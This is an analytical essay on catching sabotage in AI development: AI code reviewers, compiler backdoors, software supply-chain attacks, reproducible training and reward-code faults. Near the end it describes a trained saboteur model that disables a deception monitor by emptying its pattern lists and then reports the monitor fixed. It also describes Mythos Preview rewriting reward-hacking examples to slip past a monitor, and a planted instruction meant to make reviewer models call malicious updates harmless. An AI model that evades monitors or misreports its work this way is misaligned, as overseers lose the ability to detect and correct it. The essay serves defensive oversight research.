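Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when malicious changes are rare. Suppose one of 10,000 changes is malicious, and the reviewer has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It will flag about 100 innocent changes (9,999 × 0.01) and has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious one. A flagged change therefore has only about a 0.9% chance of being malicious (0.9 ÷ 100.9). These rates are not pessimistic, since IntelGuard, the best tool in the study by Guo and colleagues, had a slightly higher hit rate but also a higher false-alarm rate.

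The alarms are still useful. A flagged change is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. At ten minutes each, reading the 101 flagged changes would take about 17 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000.

A second, more expensive check can then examine only the flagged changes. If it also has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first reviewer's, about one false alarm will remain. The chance that a change flagged twice is malicious rises to 45%. But both checks must catch the malicious change, so the combined hit rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

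| Checks | Changes sent to the second check | False alarms left | Combined hit rate | Chance that a remaining alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | None | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Second check with independent errors | 101 | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Second check that repeats 20% of the first check's false alarms | 101 | 20 | 81% | 4% |
| First check made more sensitive (99% hits, 5% false alarms), then the independent second check | 501 | 5 | 89% | 15% |

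In the third row, the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. The second check still removes most of the false alarms, but 24 out of 25 of the remaining alarms are false. Letting the first check raise more alarms, as in the last row, recovers most of the lost hits but adds about 400 investigations.

Datadog later adopted a design of this kind. *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) describes a cheap first model that clears most changes and a stronger one that investigates the rest. The second model can open other files, look up the history of the change's author and check whether someone quietly reversed an earlier change. In one real attack, the first model detected a command hidden in a file's name, and the second found that the author's account was seven days old.

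Datadog says the second stage reduced false alarms from 17 to zero on 690 test changes. Its published accuracy figures imply that the system missed one malicious change both with and without the second stage. The second stage can't catch a change that the first has already cleared, so Datadog made the first stage flag changes more readily. It estimates that the first stage costs 1.6 cents for a small package of about 5,000 tokens and that an investigation costs 17 cents. Checking 10,000 changes of that size would cost about $160, plus $17 to investigate 101 of them, so the main expense would be the time people spend reviewing the remaining alarms.

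These calculations leave out innocent mistakes, which an AI reviewer checking training code for sabotage will also find if it is good at finding flaws. In the re-review of the University of Minnesota's Linux patches, about 15% of accepted changes contained one. At that rate, 10,000 changes would contain about 1,500 real flaws and perhaps one act of sabotage. Even if the reviewer were right about every flaw, investigators would still have about 1,500 possible cases of sabotage. It therefore makes sense to fix all the flaws but investigate the author only when something else is suspicious, such as a misleading description or a change to code the author had no reason to touch.

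### When to trust the reviewer

An AI reviewer may share the author's blind spots, most obviously when it is another copy of the model that wrote the change. Even models from different companies can make the same mistake. All three models that Wyss and colleagues tested flagged a harmless update that replaced an abandoned package with a notice that it had been abandoned.

Using another company's model as the reviewer should still help, particularly if the model that wrote the code might have a backdoor or hidden loyalty. Giving the reviewer different evidence may help as much, judging by the large gap between SocketAI and IntelGuard. Adding more reviewers does not always help. Guo and colleagues found that the best combinations of tools reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for IntelGuard alone, but that combining a good tool with one that raised too many false alarms could give worse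 results than using the good tool alone.

The AI reviewer also reads text that the suspect may have written. When Wyss and colleagues planted an instruction telling the model to report an update as harmless, all three models they tested treated it as a sign of malice. That is reassuring, but the instruction was blunt. In separate tests, they got malicious code past all three models by modestly rewriting it. A plausible comment or function name might also mislead a model without giving it any instruction, much as Opus 4.6 made a correct finding in Quesma's test and then reasoned its way to rejecting it.

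One precaution is to have the model review each change twice, first without comments or a description and then with them. If it rates the change as less suspicious after reading the author's explanation, a person can check whether the explanation is true. Removing comments removes useful context, so the first review will probably raise more false alarms. The model should not be able to approve a sensitive change by itself, because anyone who could mislead it could then get sabotage approved without a human accomplice.

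The reviewer is software that somebody can change. Datadog's list of patterns to ignore reduces alarms, but each entry exempts some code from scrutiny. Someone who could add an entry, edit the prompt or switch to a weaker model could make the reviewer miss a later change without touching the training stack. An AI company would therefore need to put the reviewer's prompt, settings and exceptions under the same two-person rule as its reward code. It would also need to prevent people whose code the reviewer checks from approving edits to the reviewer.

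## Is the code that was reviewed the code that runs?

Reviewers, whether people or AI tools, mostly read source code, but machines run the programs built from it. If the build adds malicious code, or someone swaps the finished program, even a perfect review of the source will miss the change. Auditors therefore also need evidence that the program in use corresponds to the approved source.

### A backdoor that is in no source file

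A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Most compilers are written in the language they translate, so an older version of a compiler usually builds the next one. Ken Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture how a backdoor could pass from one version to the next.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes making a compiler recognise the source of the Unix login program and mistranslate it, so that login also accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. He then added a second trick, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both tricks into the compiled result. After compiling that version once, he could delete both from the source. Every compiler built with the resulting binary would still have the backdoor, but no source file would contain it.

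Thompson said he had read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics, an older operating system. He tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. He concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely write themselves. Taken literally, that would rule out auditing any AI system, because every training stack depends on other people's compilers, including Nvidia's.

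### Wheeler's answer

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes how to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. Henry Spencer had posted the idea online in 1998. Here, A is the suspect compiler, S is its published source and T is the second compiler.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A, bit for bit. This is only a control, to show that the compiler gives the same output each time. Thompson's compiler would pass it too.
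2. Compile S with T, and call the result X. X will not be identical to A, because T translates code in its own way. But if S really is the source of A, X should do the same job as A.
3. Compile S with X, and compare the result with A.

If S is the true source of A, then X and A are two translations of the same program. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so the result of step 3 should be identical to A. If A contains something that S does not, the result will differ from A. A is not used in steps 2 and 3, so it can't affect the result.

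T only has to be free of a hidden reaction to S that matches the one in A, even if it is untrustworthy in other ways. An attacker would therefore need to have corrupted both compilers in compatible ways. Wheeler suggests making this less likely by choosing a T that comes from unrelated developers or is older than A. T can be very slow, since it only has to compile one program.

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), added a formal proof and applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, which builds much of the software on Linux, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. A mismatch can have innocent causes, such as a time stamp in the output or an ordinary bug, so it calls for an investigation but does not prove sabotage by itself.

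A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so any backdoor in the source is also in the program. Wheeler also warns that an attacker could add self-preserving code to one version of a compiler's source and remove it from the next, so that someone who reads only the first and last versions sees nothing wrong. He recommends repeating the test on every release. Anyone auditing an AI codebase's history should likewise read reverted changes as well as the code that remains.

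Wheeler proposes that trusted bodies run the test and publish a hash of each program they have checked, so few organisations would need to run it themselves. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The source code could stay secret, so the method could in principle cover proprietary compilers such as Nvidia's, if the company agreed and a second compiler could compile the source code.

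### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sells Orion, a set of programs that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders first got into its development systems on 4 September 2019, according to a company timeline reported by Krebs on Security (2021). CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, reports in *SUNSPOT* that the intruders' malware replaced one source file with an altered copy while Orion was being built, then restored the original. Engineers reading the source at any other time would have seen the correct file.

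SolarWinds then signed the affected updates as its own and sent them out from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, although SecurityWeek reports that the attackers chose only a few hundred of them to receive further malware. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network. The intruders had first entered SolarWinds' systems 15 months earlier.

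A defender could have looked for two mismatches, one between the files the compiler read and the files in the repository, and one between the finished program and what the same source would have produced on a clean machine. The first check had to happen during the build, because a comparison before or after it would have found nothing wrong. The second works at any time, but only if untampered builds of the same source are identical.

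XZ Utils is a file compression tool included in nearly every Linux system. Over about three years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan became a maintainer and inserted a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on machines that accept remote logins through SSH (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*).

Andres Freund, a database developer, found the xz backdoor by accident, after noticing that SSH logins on his test systems were using too much computing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He measured a login attempt at 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected release and before most Linux distributions had adopted it.

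The archive that distributions downloaded contained a line that was missing from the public repository. That line brought in code hidden in two repository files that looked like test data. Freund noticed that no test in the first affected version used those files. A script could have found both the extra line and the unused files, and either would have justified a closer look.

Nobody seems to have made the comparison, and even if someone had, the difference might not have seemed odd. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that developers of C programs often prepare release archives by hand, with slightly modified source. It suggests that distributions should take code directly from the repository, or that projects should make their archives reproducible, so that everything in them comes from auditable code. Jia Tan could still have put the missing line in the repository,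 but other developers could then have seen it in the history.

Rebuilding the program from the same archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because the archive itself contained it. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes rebuilding from an independently obtained archive and checking that the two programs are identical. The rebuild would have to match real conditions closely, because Freund found that the backdoor entered the program only in certain kinds of build, such as those for Debian packages. A comparison using another kind of build might have produced two clean copies.

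Another defence is to isolate the stages of a build from each other, which doesn't require anyone to recognise malicious code. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) found that building XZ in a restricted environment that does this would have kept the backdoor out of the finished library.

An AI tool might also have detected the change in the compiled program. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which language models summarised the differences between compiled copies of an older version of XZ and the compromised one. GPT-5 classified the change as malicious whether it read its own summary or one by the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini classified it as malicious when it read GPT-5's summary, but as harmless when it read its own. The XZ backdoor was already famous, so the models may have been trained on text about it, and one case isn't enough to estimate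 a detection rate.

### Attacks on software that AI developers install

Several attacks on AI developers have gone through PyPI, the Python repository, without altering the source code that reviewers would have read.

In December 2022, some people who installed PyTorch's nightly version, an untested daily build, also received a package that PyTorch's developers hadn't written. PyTorch kept a dependency called torchtriton on its own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip, the standard installer, chose that one. The uploaded package collected information from the user's machine, including private login keys. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and reserved the old name.

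Ultralytics makes widely used image-recognition software. In December 2024, four of its releases on PyPI contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. A user exposed the first of these releases by reporting that the package contained code missing from the project's public source. Comparing the package with the source could also have exposed the XZ backdoor.

| Package | Dates | Exposure | How it came to light |
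|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly (torchtriton) | 25–30 December 2022 | About five days | PyTorch's notice does not explain |
| Ultralytics | 4–7 December 2024 | About 12 hours for the first of four versions | A user compared the package with the source |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | The malware crashed a user's machine |
| Telnyx | 27 March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine |

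The exposure times for LiteLLM and Telnyx come from PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026). Telnyx is a package for telephone services. LiteLLM is closer to the serving stack because it passes an application's requests to models from many companies. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, it had more than 95 million downloads a month.

The attack on LiteLLM apparently began with Trivy, a scanner for known weaknesses that the project used in its release process and that attackers had already compromised. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign through npm and the security company Checkmarx. The attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the source on GitHub remained clean.

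The malware searched each machine for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials. At an AI company, this could let an outsider sign in as an engineer and change the training code under that engineer's name.

The attackers made a mistake that helped to expose them, and without it their code might have stayed available for longer. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the code kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, an AI company. A developer there investigated with Claude Code and published the conversation, which Willison (2026) links to. It ends with a warning that anyone installing the package would be infected and that PyPI needed to know immediately. FutureSearch claims in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) to have been the first to report the attack.

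It was available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's notice, but Integrity360's timeline implies almost three hours. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI runs the repository. An affected company should still check a longer period. LiteLLM itself advises checking everything installed until 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

During the 152-minute attack, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period. So about 46% of installations must have been set to fetch whatever version was newest. The number of infected machines is unknown, because one machine can download a package many times.

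Afterwards, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier packages and 20 container images with the source recorded for each, and found that all matched. This kind of comparison is fairly easy for Python packages because they often contain readable source. PyTorch also contains compiled code, which is harder to match to its source.

### What pinned versions, rebuilds and signatures prove

Pinning fixes the exact version of each dependency, as vLLM's list now does. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image relied on pinned versions. PyPI recommends a lock file that also records the hash of each package, so that the installer rejects a file with the right version number but different contents. A matching hash proves only that the package is the one somebody chose earlier. If that person locked a malicious version while it was available, the installer will keep installing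 it.

PyPI also suggests a cooldown, under which an installer ignores anything published in the last few days. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Ultralytics, because PyPI removed them sooner. It would not have been enough for torchtriton, which was available for five days, or for XZ or SolarWinds. A cooldown also relies on somebody else finding the problem first. Researchers can scan new packages without installing them on working machines, but FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because one of its machines had just installed it. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the cooldown, which gives an attacker a reason to present malware as an urgent fix.

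With a reproducible build, several organisations can build the same source separately and compare the results. Identical programs are strong evidence that no single build machine added code, as one did at SolarWinds. The developers first have to remove every harmless cause of variation, such as time stamps and the order in which the computer lists files. This can be hard in a large codebase, as a British centre found when it tried for years to match Huawei's programs to their source. Identical programs can still contain a backdoor that was in the source, or one that every builder's compiler inserts.

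Signed provenance takes less work, but it requires trusting the build service. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google introduced in 2021 and based on its internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg. SLSA has three build levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it shows | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a record of its source and steps | How the developer says the program was made | Whether the record is true, since anyone could forge it |
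| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | That the program came from that service and nobody altered it afterwards | Whether someone interfered during the build |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | That one build could not easily alter another or forge its record | Whether the source is safe and the service itself is sound |

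A missing level 2 record can expose a package that someone uploaded outside the normal process, but only if earlier releases had such records. The LiteLLM attack used this kind of upload, but the missing record would not have looked suspicious, because LiteLLM adopted the PyPI feature that provides these records only after the attack. An archive that a maintainer prepares at home, like the one for XZ, can't reach level 2.

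The Ultralytics attack shows why a valid signature may not be enough. PyPI found that the first two malicious versions came from the project's own automated build, which the attackers had corrupted, and had genuine records naming the right project. The attackers uploaded the last two versions with a stolen password-like token, so those had no such records. The corruption had spread through a cache, a store of files that different builds reuse. Level 3 is meant to prevent builds from tampering with each other in this way.

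None of the three levels requires anyone to have read the source. A later version of SLSA added a separate set of levels for source code, the highest of which requires a second person to review each change. To know that its training program came from reviewed code, an AI company therefore needs records of both the build and the review, and a check on the cluster that blocks any program without them.

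### Checking the weights a server loads

The program can match its source exactly and still load the wrong model. Someone with access to the stored weights could train an approved model a little further and save the result under the same name, without changing the code or the build.

A hash can detect changes to a model's finished weights because they are stored as an ordinary file. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights at two bytes each, so the file is about 64 gigabytes and takes about a minute to hash at one gigabyte a second. If the server compares the result with the hash recorded when the model was approved, it can refuse to load any other file, including a copy with a single edited weight.

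Operators often compress weights to use less memory, which produces a new file with a new hash. The company then needs to record how it did the conversion, so that someone can repeat it and check that the approved weights produce the compressed ones. Merging checkpoints, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, requires the same kind of record. Both are short calculations on fixed files, so someone can check them much like reproducible builds.

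A separate program, controlled by different people, should also calculate the hash of the loaded weights, because a tampered loading program could report the approved hash whatever it had loaded. The company also has to record hashes for the system prompt and settings. A check at loading won't detect later changes to the weights in the server's memory. And if a saboteur corrupted the model before its approval, the approved hash will be the corrupted model's, so the check will pass.

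### Re-running part of a training run

During training the weights change at every step, so nobody can approve a hash of them in advance. An auditor can only check whether training from one checkpoint with the recorded code, data and settings produces the next. The auditor can test this directly by rerunning that part of the training, but two runs usually give slightly different weights even when nobody has tampered with them.

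The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part finishes first, the number of chips, or the version of a library. Each small difference alters the weights slightly, and later steps build on the altered weights, so after many steps the two models differ throughout.

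Developers can remove this variation by fixing the order, but then some parts of the chip must wait for others. The DASH paper of January 2026 reports that requiring a fixed order slowed the backward pass of attention in FlashAttention-3 by up to 37.9%. A whole training run would slow down by less, because this step takes up only part of the run. The paper's scheduling method made the step up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing deterministic version.

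Making a model's answers repeatable also slows down serving. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with repeatable answers. SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their version. Unrepeatable answers affect training too, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers. An auditor who can't reproduce those answers has to accept the logged ones without confirming that the recorded model wrote them.

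If the whole process is repeatable, the training program could record a hash of every checkpoint in a log that the training team can't alter. After the run, the auditor would pick segments at random, repeat each from its starting checkpoint and compare the final hash with the log. If the hashes match, the recorded code and data produced those weights, and nobody ran different code or edited the weights during that segment.

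The amount of extra computing depends on how many segments the auditor repeats. A 50-day run with a checkpoint every hour has 1,200 segments, so repeating 12 of them adds 1%. If someone had interfered with a tenth of all segments, an auditor who chose 12 at random would have about a 72% chance of picking at least one affected segment (1 − 0.9¹²). If only one segment were affected, the chance would be 1%. To have a 95% chance of finding interference in 12 of the 1,200, the auditor would have to repeat about 265, or 22% of the run. If fixing the order also made training 10% slower, total computing time would rise by about a third (1.1 × 1.22 = 1.34).

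Keeping all 1,200 checkpoints would also take about 460 terabytes of storage. To resume training, common methods need two more numbers for each weight, so a full checkpoint of a 32-billion-weight model takes up about 384 gigabytes if each number uses four bytes.

Random re-runs are therefore a poor way to catch a single edit. Hashes can catch one common kind, a change to a saved checkpoint, without repeating any training. If the program records a hash of the checkpoint when saving it and another when loading it, the two will differ if anyone edited the file in between.

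When a re-run does not match the original, the auditor has to find where the two runs first differed. Verde, a system that the company Gensyn described in 2025, does this for two computers that produce different results. It finds the first step on which they differ, then narrows the difference to a single operation, which a referee recalculates. If the log has a hash for every step, finding the step in a segment of 1,000 takes about ten comparisons, because each one halves the range. Verde relies on a library that keeps the order of calculations the same across different types of hardware, which standard software does not do.

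A matching re-run, like Wheeler's test, shows only that the inputs produced the output. Reward code that accepts wrong answers will accept them again in the re-run. Training is also harder to check with independent tools than compilation is. Wheeler could use an unrelated compiler because the final output should still be identical, but an unrelated numerical library would normally round differently, so the results wouldn't match. The auditor therefore has to repeat the training with the same library, including any flaw someone has put in it.

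## Would the effects of a hidden change give it away?

A flaw that a re-run can't expose may still cause an odd loss curve, a lower test score or a strange answer that someone notices. Too few cases of sabotage are public to estimate how long that would take. The best available evidence comes from accidental faults that developers found in their own systems and described, although sabotage would probably go unnoticed for longer.

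### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults made Claude models give some users worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

One fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, accidentally sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some people kept getting poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the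 fault appeared, and took two more weeks to extend it to every platform.

Another fault was easier to see. From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips occasionally made the models produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change after eight days.

A well-intentioned correction exposed the remaining fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, corrected it and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the compiler for Google's chips. This bug sometimes caused completely wrong results when the software picked out the most probable tokens. It came and went depending on which operations ran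 before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

A reviewer of that change would have seen a valid fix and the removal of code that no longer seemed necessary. The faulty code was in a compiler that the reviewer had no reason to open.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed all three faults. According to the company, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its answer to a test question may still be right. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Because the faults had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's load-balancing change.

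Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. At its worst, the routing fault was 20 times as common as it had been at first, which probably made it easier to find. A deliberate fault that stayed at 0.8% might have lasted much longer.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. A test on a separate machine can't detect a fault in how requests reach the servers.

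### An averaging error in training software

Gradient accumulation lets software train on a batch of text that is too large for the available memory. The software processes the batch in pieces, adds up the adjustments and updates the weights once. *Gradient accumulation*, Hugging Face's guide for its widely used Transformers library, gives an example in which four pieces of eight texts each have the same effect as one batch of 32.

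Many libraries got this wrong when the pieces had different numbers of tokens. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, should be averaged over all the tokens in the batch. Instead, they averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results.

Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90.

- **Correct:** (20 + 90) ÷ (10 + 90) = 1.10
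- **Faulty:** (20 ÷ 10 + 90 ÷ 90) ÷ 2 = (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.50

The faulty method gives each token in the short piece nine times as much influence as each token in the long one. The model therefore learns more from short texts than its developers intended. Training continues without crashing. The two methods give the same result when both pieces have the same number of tokens, so a test that uses only such pieces will pass.

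The error can raise or lower the loss. If the short piece had a total loss of 10 and the long one 180, the correct average would be 1.90 and the faulty one would again be 1.50. Someone who expected a fault to make the loss look worse would instead see an improvement.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) credits one researcher with discovering the gradient accumulation error in 2021 and another, Benjamin Marie, with rediscovering it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael, who develop the training library Unsloth, published a correction on 15 October. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) acknowledged that the error had been in Transformers "for some time". *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) states that the Unsloth team's report showed critical problems of this kind in most training frameworks. About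 three years therefore passed between the first known discovery and the general correction, even though anyone could read the code of libraries such as Transformers.

People noticed the error because training runs that should have matched did not. Daniel and Michael split a batch of 16 texts into different numbers of pieces, and the loss was always higher with more pieces. Other researchers had already seen the same effect with more precise numbers, which counted against the popular theory that rounding was the cause. When Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which showed that this division was the source of the error.

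They also measured how far the trained weights were from those of the unsplit run. Rounding alone produced a distance of 0.0068, while the faulty method produced distances of 0.0196 to 0.0286. The fault's effect was only about three to four times as large as the harmless variation from rounding, so an auditor who had not measured that variation could easily have dismissed the effect. They did not report how much worse the resulting models performed.

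Hugging Face's fix replaced one line of the loss calculation with two. The old line was correct for a single batch and wrong only when code elsewhere split the batch, so a reviewer who read just that function would probably have approved it.

### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this text away from the code that scores answers during reinforcement learning. If the reasoning affects the score, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what the model is doing. Investigators would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

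In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

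Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Opus 4.6's training also had a separate error of this kind, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding that error.

Redwood thinks that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the larger error, provided the reader knew to look for reasoning. If 8% of inputs contain the fault, the chance that none of 100 random ones does is about 0.02% (0.92¹⁰⁰). If the fault were in only 0.01% of inputs, a sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including even one example.

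An automated test could cover far more cases. Redwood suggests taking a recorded episode, changing only the reasoning, and scoring it again. If the score changes more than it does when the unchanged episode is scored twice, the reward code is probably reading the reasoning. Redwood estimates that noticing the fault in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admits it is guessing about how Anthropic works internally.

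An auditor could use the same method to look for sabotage. For example, the score for a mathematics answer should not depend on which company the question mentions, so the auditor can change the company's name and score the answer again. The auditor doesn't need to understand the reward code to do this, but does need to think of the right detail to change.

### A fault that also switched off the log

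Complaints and odd scores can alert a company to a problem only if some record of it reaches the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that also removed that record. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

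The cause was a single setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so a lack of alarms looked the same as a lack of dangerous requests. Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

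Anthropic concluded that similar faults it doesn't know about are now more likely. A company can look for them by regularly sending a harmless test message through every route by which users reach the model. The filter must be set to block this message. If no block appears in the log, either the filter or the log has failed.

### What loss curves and benchmarks can show

The accidental faults suggest which kinds of sabotage each form of monitoring could detect. A comparison run here means training or running the system twice, with one known difference.

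| Hidden change | Loss curve | Benchmarks | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden damage to the weights | Visible jump | Lower scores if the damage lasts | Clear difference from an undamaged run |
| Averaging error present from the start | No jump | Perhaps slightly lower scores | Clear difference if the runs split batches differently |
| Worse mix of training data | No reliable sign | Lower scores in the affected subject, if a test covers it | Shows which mix works better, but not why someone chose it |
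| Reward code that accepts wrong answers | Reward may look unusually good | Lower scores if separate code marks the answers | Difference if one run uses independent reward code |
| Behaviour that needs a trigger | Little or no sign | Normal scores unless a test contains the trigger | No difference unless a test contains the trigger |
| Altered evaluation code | No sign | False scores | No difference if both runs use the altered code |

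Small losses of quality are hard to find because test scores vary by chance. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The difference between two versions tested on separate questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point loss would usually go undetected. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the company would need about 25,000 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If both versions answered the same questions and only 5% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, about 4,000 questions would be enough. Claude's routing fault, which originally affected 0.8% of requests, would have lowered an average score by less than one point even if it had ruined every answer it affected.

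Average scores are even less useful for detecting conditional behaviour. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it.

Faults in evaluation code are especially dangerous because the company relies on that code to find other faults. One safeguard is to keep an old checkpoint whose score is known and score it again whenever the evaluation code changes. If its score changes and nobody can explain why, the change is in the measurement. Having a separate team write its own scoring program would also help, though neither safeguard works if the model has seen the test questions during training. An instance of Claude that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report criticised it on this point, according to The Next Web. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations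 had leaked into the training data.

Comparison runs are most useful when two results must agree. Splitting a batch differently should not change the loss beyond rounding, and a calculation on an AI chip should closely match the same calculation on an ordinary processor. Developers can run such tests on small models with little compute, and either test would have exposed one of the accidental faults. But a flaw that affects both runs equally will go unnoticed.

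### Watching what the model learns to exploit

A flaw in reward code may become visible when the model exploits it. Models in training often reward hack, meaning they get a high score without doing the task as intended. If monitoring software detects a model repeatedly getting full marks for bad work, engineers can examine the code that awarded them.

Anthropic checks its training tasks for such flaws in advance and then monitors the model's attempts during training. For Mythos Preview, the advance check found many problems but missed some. Anthropic also tested a key part of the monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking. That part flagged about 90% of the examples often enough for Anthropic to have rated them as severe.

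It did not reliably detect one kind, a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it. Sabotaged reward code could produce similar records, in which a wrong answer receives a high score. A monitor is unlikely to detect this unless it can work out the right answer itself.

Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, all were still detected often enough to count as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40% fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. The test may be more realistic for an insider who can run the monitor as often as they like, which is a reason to restrict access to the monitor and log each use.

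### An audit that caught three saboteurs

Before releasing a model, a company can also test whether the model behaves as if it has been corrupted. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) examined how well Anthropic's own tests do this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work. They used the starting model and another harmless version as controls.

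In one test, a saboteur model had to repair a monitor that searched AI outputs for signs of deception and other dangerous behaviour. The monitor was crashing because it used too much memory. The model stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, so that it would no longer detect anything, and then reported that the monitor was fixed.

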